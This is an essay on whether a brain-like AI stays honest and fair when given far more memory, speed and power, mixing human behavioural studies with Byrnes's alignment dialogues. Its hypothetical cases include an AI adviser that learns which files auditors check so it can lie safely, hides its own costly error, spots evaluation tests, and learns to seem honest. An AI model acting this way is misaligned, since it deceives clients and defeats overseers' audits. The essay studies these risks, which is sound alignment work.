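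C. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne tested a different explanation in *Escaping Affect* (2011). They showed people either one child from Darfur or eight. People who expected to be asked for money felt less compassion for the eight than for the one, but the others showed no such drop. In a second experiment, the drop appeared only in people who were good at controlling their emotions. In a third, it appeared when the researchers told people to damp down their feelings, but not when they told people to let the feelings come. Apparently, people could feel for eight children but avoided it when they expected to be asked for money.

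If the failure that Västfjäll and colleagues describe happens because people can't picture the crowd, a wider span of attention would fix it. If Cameron and Payne are right that people look away to avoid distress, a wider span would mostly remove the excuse that they can't picture everyone, and it might even strengthen their motive to look away. Suppose Ruth feels one unit of distress for each suffering person she attends to. With room for four people, she never feels more than four units at once. With room for four hundred, she could feel four hundred, and would have a hundred times as much reason to think about something else.

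Later work is a little more encouraging. In *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), Cameron and colleagues let people choose repeatedly between describing someone in a photograph and trying to share that person's feelings. Most preferred to avoid empathy, and they said it took more effort. When the researchers told people they were good at empathy, the avoidance went away. If people avoid empathy partly because it is tiring, a mind with capacity to spare should avoid it less.

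The original effect may also be small. A 2016 review by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found that people were only slightly more generous to a single identified victim than to others, with a correlation of about 0.05. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated a classic experiment on this with about 1,000 people in 2023, they found no effect. So the experiments provide some evidence that looking away is motivated, but they don't show how often people's compassion fails for this reason.

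### A mediator with 400 parties

Suppose four households share a well that is running low, and Ruth is mediating. One family has a sick child, one grows vegetables to sell, and the other two mainly want to be sure that nobody is cheating. Ruth can just about hold all four interests in her working memory, so she can consider them together and find a plan that each household can accept.

Now suppose there are 400 households, which use equal amounts of water and must cut their total use by 20%. Ruth can't keep 400 interests in mind, so she sorts the households into groups and proposes that everyone use 20% less. She doesn't notice that 12 households, with dialysis patients or newborn babies, can't cut back at all. An enlarged Ruth could see all 400 together, exempt those 12 and work out what the other 388 would have to do:

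400 × 20% = 80 households' worth of water

80 ÷ 388 ≈ 20.6%

A plan that spared the 12 would leave everyone else 0.6 percentage points worse off. A patient human with a spreadsheet could also find this plan if she thought to ask the right question. A mediator with a larger memory is more likely to notice the 12 without looking for them.

The same view of the town would be useful to a mediator who mainly wanted her plan to pass. With a majority of 201 households, she could offer those 201 a cut of only 10% and make the other 199 pay for it:

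80 − (201 × 10%) = 59.9 households' worth of water

59.9 ÷ 199 ≈ 30.1%

With 400 households, she could also play 79,800 pairs off against each other, compared with 6 among the original four. Her choice of plan would depend on whether she cares more about the 12 households or about winning the vote, not on how much memory she has.

The households would also respond to Ruth. Byrnes points out that if someone cares how you feel, you can influence them by feeling worse, or by pretending to. With 400 households, Ruth would see a lot of exaggerated misery. A better memory should help her spot it, because she could compare what people told her in March with what they told her in June.

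### Defending what one already wants

Extra capacity might also make people better at fooling themselves. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which they circulated in 2013 and published in 2017. They gave about 1,100 Americans invented results from a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
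| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The cream did harm, but many people thought it worked because 223 is the biggest number. People who scored well on a numeracy test were more likely to get the answer right. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results about crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. These participants did better when the right answer suited their politics. The gap was about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the highly numerate. Numerate people seemed to use their skill mainly when their first impression conflicted with their politics.

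This result became well known, but it hasn't held up well. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the study in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (2021), using an analysis they had committed to in advance, and didn't find the extra bias among highly numerate people. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) then tested a large representative sample of Americans on five political issues. People still did better when the answer suited their politics, but numerate people were more accurate whether they liked the answer or not.

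So there is little reason to think better reasoners are more biased. Skill didn't cancel the bias either. With more memory, the mediator would make fewer mistakes about the water supply, but she might still go easier on the households she liked.

### Cooperation and honesty

Clever people seem to cooperate more, at least in the right conditions. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos sorted people into groups by their scores on an intelligence test, without telling them, and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by cheating a partner who cooperates. The groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but cooperation then rose to high levels in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. Garett Jones (2008) had found a similar pattern in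 older experiments at American universities, where students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test.

It would be a mistake to read this as kindness. Suppose both players get 3 points in a round if they cooperate, and 1 point if they both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 5. The partner will never cooperate again after being cheated. If there is always a three-in-four chance of another round, the game lasts four rounds on average:

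Always cooperate: 3 × 4 = 12

Always cheat: 5 + (1 × 3) = 8

If there is only a one-in-four chance of another round, it lasts about 1.33 rounds on average:

Always cooperate: 3 × 1.33 ≈ 4

Always cheat: 5 + (1 × 0.33) ≈ 5.3

A selfish player who can do this calculation will cooperate in the long game and cheat in the short one. Consistent with this, Proto and colleagues found that when they made another round less likely, the more intelligent groups no longer cooperated more than the less intelligent ones. Intelligence helped people see that cooperating was in their interest, and it isn't clear what the same people would do when it wasn't.

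The evidence on honesty is more mixed. In *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth* (2017), Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private, and let them leave the base half an hour earlier for each point they reported. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance tests reported lower rolls on average, which suggests they lied less. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) combined 48 samples and found that intelligence had almost no correlation with manipulativeness, narcissism or psychopathy. This counts against both the stereotype of the evil genius and the idea that clever people are naturally good.

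These studies compare different people. Experiments that change how much thinking similar people can do are closer to enlarging an AI's working memory. Anna van 't Veer, Mariëlle Stel and Ilja van Beest (2014) had 173 people roll dice for money while doing either an easy or a demanding memory task. Those with the easy task reported suspiciously high rolls, while those with the demanding one didn't, so people apparently needed some spare working memory to lie.

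Nils Köbis and colleagues (2019) found a different pattern when they combined 73 such comparisons, with 12,711 participants. The studies used time pressure and other methods to make people act on intuition. Acting on intuition raised the odds of lying by about 46% when the lie hurt nobody in particular, but made no clear difference when it hurt a specific person. More room to think may therefore make people more honest in some situations and less honest in others.

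Sebastian Speer, Ale Smidts and Maarten Boksem (2020) offer a possible explanation. In their small brain-imaging study, areas involved in self-control were more active when people who usually cheated were honest, and when people who were usually honest cheated. If that holds up, extra control lets people act against their habits, whether those habits are honest or dishonest. It would therefore do little to make an already honest AI more honest.

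### Never forgetting an injury

Developers who enlarged an AI's working memory would probably give it excellent long-term memory too. Suppose Ruth's brother once borrowed her savings and lied about it. After twenty years she has forgotten most of what he said, and they get on well. She might not have forgiven him if she could still remember every word.

Some people come close to remembering like this. Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh (2006) described a woman who could recall nearly every day of her life since her early teens. She found her memory exhausting and couldn't stop it. Michael McCullough, Giacomo Bono and Lindsey Root (2007) followed people who had recently been hurt by someone, and found that they became less forgiving after brooding on the offence more than usual.

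But remembering an injury is different from brooding on it. *What It Takes to Forgive* (2010), by Tila Pronk and colleagues, found that people with better executive control, the ability to direct their thoughts, forgave more easily, apparently because they could stop themselves from brooding. The woman with the remarkable memory lacked this control over her recollections. An AI that could recall an injury perfectly, but only when it chose to, might forgive more easily than most people. With a larger working memory, it could also consider the lie together with the brother's debts at the time, his apology and the twenty years of Sunday lunches since.

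Forgetting also protects people who haven't hurt anybody. A mediator who remembered every foolish remark that 400 households had made could embarrass any of them. Even if she never would, they might start to treat her differently.

### When plans get better

A larger memory also allows longer and more detailed plans. This is relevant to the dispute in Byrnes's 2026 notes over whether a consequentialist desire, such as wanting people to be happy in the future, would slowly change the norms that conflict with it.

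The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue compares this to a known problem with rules for AI. If designers forbid one route to a goal, a good planner takes the nearest route that is still allowed. Suppose the mediator thinks the town would be happiest under permanent sedation, but the town's norms forbid drugging people without consent. She could respect the norms and still praise tranquillisers, make them cheap, and support each small relaxation of the rules until, perhaps without her ever intending it, almost everyone consented.

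The optimist expects the part of the mediator that respects norms to have the same foresight, and to object. The pessimist replies that the wish to act well was supposed to be safe because it isn't about outcomes, yet the optimist now relies on it to take the distant future into account. The optimist answers that Approval Reward has always produced desires about both conduct and outcomes, and that the two can be part of one story. The mediator wants to be a good force in the world, which includes both how she treats people today and what becomes of the town. The pessimist responds that she will still face trade-offs, and that her concern for the future may be too weak to affect what she does.

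The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, an essay on AI and virtue ethics, makes a more radical argument, that rational people don't have final goals. They act according to practices, such as medicine or mathematics, which have their own standards for doing things well. On this view, sedating the town wouldn't count as successful mediation, because it wouldn't be mediation. This describes a conscientious mediator quite well. But on Byrnes's account, Sympathy Reward would still make her want people to feel good by whatever means, so a brain-like AI would have that troublesome desire as well as the practice.

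Byrnes's optimist also argues that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would make the AI maximise pleasure ruthlessly, while an extremely weak one would have no effect. There should therefore be a range in between where it does some good without overriding everything else. The pessimist more or less accepts this but points out that nobody knows where the range is. When asked why humans don't force each other into a life of artificial bliss, the pessimist suspects that they will in the long run.

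Even if designers got the balance right at human scale, it might not survive enlargement. Suppose being dishonest costs the mediator 100 points of pride, whatever she does it for. At human scale, the best dishonest plan she can think of would make the town 20 points happier. After enlargement, she finds one that would make it 5,000 points happier:

Before: 20 − 100 = −80

After: 5,000 − 100 = 4,900

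She now goes ahead, although her drives haven't changed. This would be exposure. Foresight doesn't help, because she sees that she is being dishonest and accepts the shame. For the optimist to be right, the shame must grow with the size of the betrayal, or rule out some betrayals however much happiness they would bring. Pride does seem to work like this to some extent, since most people would be far more ashamed of drugging a town than of lying about a birthday present. Nobody knows whether the shame would keep growing with the much larger plans an enlarged mind could make.

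### Beyond the human range

Evidence about clever people doesn't extend far enough to settle whether a trustworthy brain-like AI would stay trustworthy with far more working memory and attention. The correlations between cleverness and trustworthiness are weak, and comparing Emmy Noether with William Shockley doesn't show how either would have changed with more memory and attention. Even a strong and well-understood correlation could break down that far outside the human range.

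Suppose that people can hold three to five items in mind, and that those who can hold five are slightly kinder because they forget fewer birthdays. Suppose also that a very profitable fraud requires keeping 30 facts in mind at once. Nobody can commit this fraud, so the human data show only that more memory makes people kinder. A mind with room for 400 items could remember everyone's birthday and also commit the fraud. Researchers could not discover this risk from the human data, however many people they tested.

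Jones's relationship between test scores and cooperation also can't continue in a straight line forever, because it would eventually predict that people cooperate more than 100% of the time. It has to flatten or turn down somewhere, and we can't tell where from the universities in his data. The people in these experiments also had partners who were about as clever as they were and could retaliate if they cheated, which an enlarged AI might not have.

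A better test would be to give copies of one mind different amounts of working memory and compare how they behave. Suppose developers tested copies with room for 4, 8 and 16 items and found that the larger ones were steadily kinder. They still wouldn't know whether an even larger copy would commit a fraud that requires holding 30 items in mind at once.

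## Good conduct when nobody can check it

Ordinary people would struggle to detect a fraud if they had to hold 30 facts in mind at once to see it. An enlarged mind could therefore gain power over people even if nobody gave it any authority, because it would know when they couldn't catch it. If human honesty depends on some chance of being caught, a mind without that risk might stop being honest.

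### Power that nobody grants

Suppose a brain-like AI called Nadia advises 1,000 people on their pensions and is as honest as a decent human adviser. Each year, auditors examine 20 of her files. As far as she can tell, they choose at random, so a lie in any one file has a 2% chance of being found each year and about an 18% chance over ten years.

Then her developers give her far more working memory, while her job and files stay the same. She can now compare all the past audits at once, and she notices that the auditors only pick files with late paperwork or a recent complaint. This lets her tell in advance which lies are safe, because a lie in any other file has almost no chance of being caught.

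More time and attention would help her in similar ways. If she ran at 1,000 times human speed and an auditor waited half a minute for a reply, she would have more than eight subjective hours to prepare it. She would also never lose track of which client had heard which version of a story.

Power can also remove the consequences of being caught. If Nadia's clients could no longer manage without her, they might keep her even after discovering a lie.

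Fear of discovery might still keep a long-lived mind honest about small things it does often. If each lie had a 0.1% chance of being discovered, independently of the others, the chance of at least one of 1,000 lies being discovered would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. A mind that expects to live for a thousand years has a lot to lose if it is caught. But fear wouldn't prevent a single large lie that was safe from discovery, or that left nobody able to punish it.

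### The picture of getting caught

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says he went back and forth for a long time on whether this is a real problem, and he presents both views as a dialogue between his pessimistic and optimistic selves. The pessimist starts from the theory that people mostly act to gain prestige. He thinks the theory's supporters exaggerate, but argues that the result would be terrible if a superintelligent AI had this motive. The AI could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could feel more adulation than any human can now.

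The pessimist's other example is Byrnes himself. He thinks he is more scrupulous about honesty than most people, but when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. He pictures this only because getting caught seems at least slightly plausible. A much more capable mind could make plans in which getting caught wasn't plausible at all, and the pessimist thinks nothing would then hold it back. On this view, Approval Reward makes people cooperate only when they have comparable power and can catch and shame each other.

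In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that courts and tax offices work because something like 99% of people take pride in following norms and will go to some trouble to punish the remaining 1%. A mind with far more time, memory and attention than the people around it would have nobody of equal ability to catch it breaking those norms.

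A feeling can outlast the belief that justified it. Byrnes gives the example of sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which would make him anxious even if he knew the spider couldn't get out. So Nadia would probably still feel uneasy about lying for a while after she became certain that a lie was safe. But brains tend to unlearn a feeling that stops predicting anything. Suppose that her unease weakens by 1% every time she considers a safe lie and nothing bad follows:

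After 10 occasions: 0.99^10 ≈ 90% of the unease remains

After 500 occasions: 0.99^500 ≈ 0.7% remains

The 1% figure is invented. But if a human adviser meets ten such occasions in a career, the unease might last until retirement, and nobody would find out that it could wear off.

### An audience that doesn't exist

The optimist agrees that Approval Reward produces some desires like these, but says that it also produces pride in one's own conduct, which needn't aim at any future result. People can be moved by how they would look to Jesus, or to a cartoon character. An AI that wanted a real person's admiration might brainwash that person, which it couldn't do to a cartoon character. The pessimist replies that some people write themselves into fan fiction and have the hero compliment them, but the optimist dismisses this as very uncommon.

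The cartoon character is the better example of the two, because someone who tries to live up to a cartoon hero can't believe that the hero is watching and will judge them. Many Christians do believe this about Jesus, so they are certain that any wrongdoing will be caught.

Pride probably evolved because other people's good opinion was useful. In an article by Estrada, the psychologist Daniel Sznycer calls pride an internal reward that draws people towards acts that make others value them. Leda Cosmides adds that people have to anticipate what will bring approval rather than wait to find out. This could mean predicting how others will actually react, in which case Nadia's pride should disappear once she knows they will never find out what she did. It could also mean predicting how they would react if they knew, in which case secrecy makes no difference.

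Byrnes thinks Approval Reward can lead someone to behave well even when nobody can check, because it responds to what the person is thinking. A girl who imagines her friend watching her tell a lie feels bad while she is still planning it, whether or not the lie would work. Byrnes contrasts this with a programmer who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot visibly follows the rules. That robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules, and would cheat when they weren't looking.

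The optimist also looks again at Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. But when he is confident he is right, he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with someone in public, even though they may think less of him for it. A person who only wanted to be well thought of wouldn't react in either of these ways. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears failing at that, especially in public. This is weak evidence because people are often wrong about their own motives, but the pessimist's example has the same problem.

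The pessimist still argues that pride can keep someone behaving well in the short term, but lasts only with real approval and a real risk of getting caught. People's behavior does deteriorate in isolation, and also when they have unchecked power. The optimist hopes that designers could find what makes people depend on this contact with others and adjust it in an AI. The pessimist doubts this. If an AI keeps learning from people's reactions, new technology will eventually put it in situations where those reactions mislead it, and if it stops learning from them, its old lessons may lose their meaning.

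Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind are robust to extreme differences in power, but that this is "not automatic" and requires a particular setup. In reply to a reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he said he had strong concerns that Approval Reward wouldn't work in an AGI, but no proof that it couldn't.

### Mr Osei's pension

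One of Nadia's clients, Mr Osei, admires her and often tells her so. She discovers that she misread a form two years ago and that the mistake has cost him £9,000. He assumes the stock market caused the loss. She is certain that if she agrees with him, neither he nor anyone else who might check will ever find out.

If the pessimist is right, she used to be honest because she could picture Mr Osei's face when he discovered the truth. She no longer expects him to discover it. She now has other social motives to lie, because he will go on admiring her and she will spare him an upsetting letter. She may hesitate the first few times, out of habit.

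If the optimist is right, Nadia imagines someone she admires watching her write that the market was to blame, and knowing, as she does, that it is false. Being certain that she could fool Mr Osei doesn't change how lying feels, so she will probably tell him the truth. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes makes the same claim about Alex, who won't trick his idol Hugh even when he is extremely confident that the trick would work. But Byrnes adds that other considerations could outweigh Alex's pride. Nadia's wish not to upset Mr Osei could outweigh hers.

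The two accounts make the same prediction as long as the auditors might open the file, so her developers could not tell from ten years of honest files which account was true of her.

Her pride also depends on whose approval she imagines. A reader of that essay objected that if a person imagines approval for something that isn't good, no feedback will correct it. If Nadia's imagined judge believes that a good adviser never worries a client, she will lie to Mr Osei and feel proud of it. Another reader asked what would happen if an AI cared about approval from its own copies instead of from humans. A thousand copies of Nadia might agree that the £9,000 was not worth worrying about.

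### Two routes to pride

Byrnes describes two ways someone called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" route, Bob's friends or favourite celebrities think wine expertise is wonderful, so he takes it up and feels proud of it. In the "desire-first" route, Bob loves drinking wine, so people who talk about it with passion excite him. He comes to admire them, and he is proud to be the sort of person they would admire.

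Byrnes thinks Bob's own excitement about wine may also contribute to the desire-first route by influencing his sense of what other people feel. He used to explain this influence as a mistaken belief that others share one's tastes. A clever AI would soon correct that belief and lose any pride that depended on it. He now leans towards explaining it as "cross-talk" between thoughts, which needn't involve a false belief and so is more likely to persist as an AI becomes more intelligent. He is still quite uncertain about the details and thinks it very important to settle them.

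For an AI, the equivalent of Bob's love of wine could be a dislike of feeling confused and a delight in understanding things. Combined with Approval Reward, these feelings might lead the AI to admire people who are clear and honest, and then to take pride in being clear and honest with others. Byrnes explains his own scrupulousness this way. The feelings alone wouldn't make the AI trustworthy, since any AI with a goal has practical reasons to avoid confusion.

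Byrnes prefers this route because the other one gives designers too little control. They could choose whose approval the AI wants, for example by having a program recognise Hugh on video, but not what the AI would do to get it. Suppose Hugh approves of 100 answers during training, of which 90 are honest and 10 only sound honest. "Be honest" accounts for 90 of the rewards, while "sound honest" accounts for all 100. Byrnes also expects sounding honest to be easier to learn, because it determines Hugh's immediate reaction. If the AI learned honesty first, its designers could try to stop the training at that point, but Byrnes doubts that honesty would come first.

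A person-first Nadia would want Hugh to see her as an honest adviser, and she could achieve this by lying convincingly. If she were desire-first, she would have just worked out what went wrong with Mr Osei's pension, and she would dislike replacing a clear explanation with a false one, regardless of the auditors' habits.

Byrnes would still have the AI seek some approval from real people, because it has to share what it learns with them and because wanting their approval can lead it to respect democratic fairness. Wanting approval can also lead to flattery and brainwashing, and he hasn't worked out how to balance these effects.

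The desire-first route seems better at preventing lies than at preventing other abuses of power. Nadia might tell Mr Osei the whole truth and then move his money without asking, because she understands pensions better than he does. A love of ideas doesn't reliably prevent lies. Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who invented data for dozens of papers, told the journalist Yudhijit Bhattacharjee in 2013 that he had been on a quest for beauty instead of the truth. Designers would have to make the AI love understanding how things really are, which is harder than making it love a satisfying explanation.

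Byrnes admits that he probably likes the idea partly because it resembles his own temperament. He also calls the mechanism crazy and convoluted, and part of him is terrified of relying on it under unprecedented imbalances of power. But he is also encouraged, because nobody would have thought of it without the human example, so there may be better ideas of the same kind still to find.

### Students with money to hand out

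Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on power and selfishness, reported in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). They recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader decided how to split money with one or three followers, who had no say. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which was to gain 150 points while their followers lost 180 in total.

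Bendahan and colleagues estimated how likely leaders were to enrich themselves at a larger cost to the group:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The leaders were anonymous to their followers in every group, so these differences can't come from different chances of being caught. Power apparently made people more selfish. But 22% of the most powerful leaders still left the money alone.

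The increase has at least two possible explanations. Bendahan and colleagues suggest that leaders feel psychological discomfort for each point they take beyond what others consider fair, and that power reduces this discomfort, which would mean that power changes people. Alternatively, the discomfort may stay the same while the temptation grows, as it did for the mediator who gave up her honesty once a dishonest plan promised enough happiness. Power would then expose a disposition that people already had. The effect of the number of followers is similarly ambiguous, because when a leader took 50 points from a group of three, each follower lost only 20. Some people may have found that easier to excuse than taking 60 from one person.

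A second study of 168 leaders followed people as their power grew. The researchers first asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, then told them that only 3.3% had chosen the selfish option. All the leaders started with one follower, then 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers and, later, a very selfish option. Leaders who had scored higher for honesty on a personality questionnaire behaved better at first, but this didn't protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone.

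An AI wouldn't have testosterone, but it could have drives with similar effects. Mead (2018) proposes that narcissism, especially its exploitative and entitled side, links power to corruption. Byrnes thinks the wish to dominate comes mainly from an innate drive separate from Approval Reward, and sees no use for that drive in aligning an AI. Leaving the drive out might help, but it wouldn't remove the temptation of a larger prize.

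Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful result in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). They measured "moral identity", which is how central traits such as being fair and caring are to a person's sense of self. This is close to what Byrnes means by pride in one's conduct. The researchers had 102 students write about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to 10 points from a shared pool to improve their chances in a lottery, at the risk of emptying the pool for everyone. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points, and students with a strong one took only about 5.5.

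If that is right, power makes people act more on the values they already have, which would be good news about an AI that was decent. But writing about power is very different from having it, and experiments that rely on such reminders have a poor record. In a study by Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006), people who had recalled having power were more likely to draw an E on their forehead so that it looked right to them but backwards to anyone else. Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated this with a much larger sample in *Many Labs 3* (2016) and found no such effect. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) had 200 people adopt powerful or submissive postures. The powerful postures made people feel more powerful but, contrary to a smaller study's claim, didn't change their hormones or their appetite for risk. The Swiss experiments deserve more weight because the leaders actually controlled other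 people's money.

### Parking tickets and lost wallets

Other experiments keep people's power the same and make their lies undetectable. Often, people roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report. In *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. After running further experiments, the researchers concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest, so the pessimist and the optimist may each be partly right.

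Small hints that somebody is watching probably have little effect on how people behave. Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts (2006) put pictures next to an honesty box in a university coffee room, and people paid nearly three times as much in weeks when the picture showed a pair of eyes instead of flowers. But when Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) combined the experiments on whether pictures of eyes make people more generous, they found no overall effect. Experiments with reminders of a divine observer have also conflicted. Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan (2007) found that students who unscrambled sentences containing religious words gave a stranger $4.22 out of $10, compared with $1.84 for other students, but Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough (2015) found no effect with a larger sample. These experiments tested brief reminders, so they don't rule out an effect of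 lifelong devotion.

Real penalties do matter. Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations didn't have to pay their parking fines in New York. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that these diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets in five years. Kuwait's diplomats had about 250 each, while Norway's and Sweden's had none. After the city got permission to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, violations fell by about 98%.

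Police officers had ticketed these diplomats' cars, so their violations were known, but nobody could make them pay. The Scandinavians show that some people park legally anyway, at least for a few years and when the temptation is only a parking space. They had also grown up in countries with little corruption and would eventually go back there, whereas Nadia might never have to go back anywhere.

A larger temptation doesn't always make people behave worse. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other places in 40 countries. Employees contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet held no money, and 51% when it held the equivalent of about $13. In three of the countries, some wallets held about $94, and employees contacted the owner for 72% of those. The researchers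 suggest that keeping more money makes people feel more like thieves.

An enlarged AI would need that kind of shame, which grows with the size of the wrong. In the Swiss experiment, a bigger prize seems to have had the opposite effect. Perhaps the difference is that keeping a wallet is obviously theft, while splitting points in a game isn't. If so, Nadia's honesty would depend on how she describes what she is doing, and a mind with eight hours to prepare each reply could find many ways to describe it.

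### Lee Kuan Yew and other rulers

Lee Kuan Yew, the optimist's example of a powerful person who stayed sane, is weak evidence. He was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, but he had to deal with voters, cabinet colleagues, foreign investors and much larger neighbours. Where he behaved well, he may have done so out of pride or because he knew others could remove him.

Cruel rulers are weak evidence too. Robert Mugabe took office in Zimbabwe in 1980 promising reconciliation, and within a few years his soldiers were killing thousands of civilians. Power may have corrupted him, or he may have been willing to do this from the start. People who fight their way to the top of a country aren't a random sample of decent people. Rulers also have enemies who could overthrow or kill them, as Mugabe's army showed when it removed him in 2017, and this gives them a motive for cruelty that an AI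 might not share.

Byrnes does suggest a mechanism that could carry over to AI. Powerful people can choose their company, and Approval Reward makes flatterers pleasant to be around. Subordinates also badly want to please powerful people, so even frank subordinates start flattering them. If people came to depend on Nadia, they might praise whatever she did. She would be getting plenty of real human approval, which the pessimist says pride requires, but that approval would no longer depend on how she behaved.

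### Fifteen minutes of power

The leaders in the first Swiss experiment were in a very different position from a mind that nobody can overrule. They had power over at most three people for about fifteen minutes and earned between $12 and $21. Afterwards they were students again, with the same lecturers and friends.

A study like this can show that a claim about people is false. The 78% counts heavily against the claim that ordinary decency is enough to make people use power well, and the 22% counts against the claim that people are honest only when others might identify them. But the study can't show how many of those 22% would have resisted a million dollars or a third year in charge.

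Developers could run better experiments on an AI than on students. They could give copies of Nadia control over three clients, then thirty, then three hundred, and remove the audits for some of the copies. If the copies without audits lied more, the developers would know that her honesty had depended on the risk of getting caught.

If they didn't lie more, the result would be harder to interpret, because the experiment works only if Nadia believes that nobody is checking when her developers are. At human scale, her developers might be able to fool her. But a mind that can work out which files the auditors will open can probably also work out when a supposedly unaudited file is a test, and a Nadia who feared only getting caught would then tell Mr Osei the truth.

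## New concepts, self-modification and whether to hold values fixed

Audits can test Nadia's honesty only while she and her developers mean the same thing by "honest". After a few centuries of thought, a mind might understand the world through ideas no human has had, and its old values might not fit them. It might also learn to edit its own drives. Either development could change how it treats people, even if it never gave in to temptation.

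### A thousand accurate letters

Suppose Nadia believes that clients should decide for themselves. Mr Osei has to choose between an annuity, which pays a fixed income for life, and leaving his savings invested. At human scale, Nadia would send him an accurate letter explaining both options and would have only a vague idea of what he would choose. After enlargement, she can draft 1,000 accurate letters and predict his response to each. He would buy the annuity after reading any one of 600 of them and stay invested after reading any one of the other 400, so when she chooses a letter she also chooses his decision.

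She still wants him to decide for himself, but her idea of that assumed she didn't know what he would do. She could choose a letter at random, send the one she would have written before, or send the one he would prefer if he knew about all 1,000. Each option keeps part of what she valued, and they may lead him to different decisions.

Nadia is having an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of things a mind thinks the world contains, such as people, coins and decisions. The crisis happens when the mind adopts a better picture of the world that no longer contains the things its values were about.

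### From four squares to five

The term comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagines an AI that knows classical physics and wants to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. If its new model doesn't include atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

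Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the AI's own inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers want the AI to change the world, and an input is only a proxy that the AI might manipulate. A brain-like AI's goals would already be partly defined this way. Its innate drives would keep producing rewards after it learned new physics, which would give its values some continuity, but it could also manipulate those rewards.

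De Blanc instead proposes translating the goal into the new model. The goal is a utility function, which gives each state in the old model a number for how good it is. A mapping matches each new state to one old state, or to several with different probabilities, and the new state's value is the probability-weighted average of the old states' values. A program searches for the mapping that makes the two models' predictions match as closely as possible, both about the effects of actions and about what the AI will see.

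He tested this on an AI that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The third column below shows how the best translation from ten runs values the new squares. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing on the old square 2:

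| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was old square 4 | Value if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives the translation intact because the right end is still the right end, but the goal of standing on square 2 does not. If the programmers chose square 2 because it was one step from the left-hand door, the new square 3 should be worth nothing. If they chose it to keep the AI away from both ends, the new square 3 is the best place to stand. The translation gives the new square 3 half the full value in either case, because it depends only on how well the models predict each other, not on why the programmers chose the goal.

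De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an organism's sense of value comes from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different situations, so no single utility function could capture it. If that is also true of a brain-like AI, it would have no U to translate. The AI might instead keep some values, lose others and find that a few no longer made sense.

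### Self, other people and dumb matter

Wei Dai's *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012) begins with a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with modern particle physics. The robot's goal is defined in terms of coins, which the new model doesn't contain, so the robot crashes.

People have learned the same physics without crashing. Dai thinks this is because in everyday life they still divide the world into themselves, other people and "dumb matter", and treat pain as a sort of label attached to a person. They use physics only when they need it. One reader replied that people who learn that apples are made of atoms can still eat them as easily as before.

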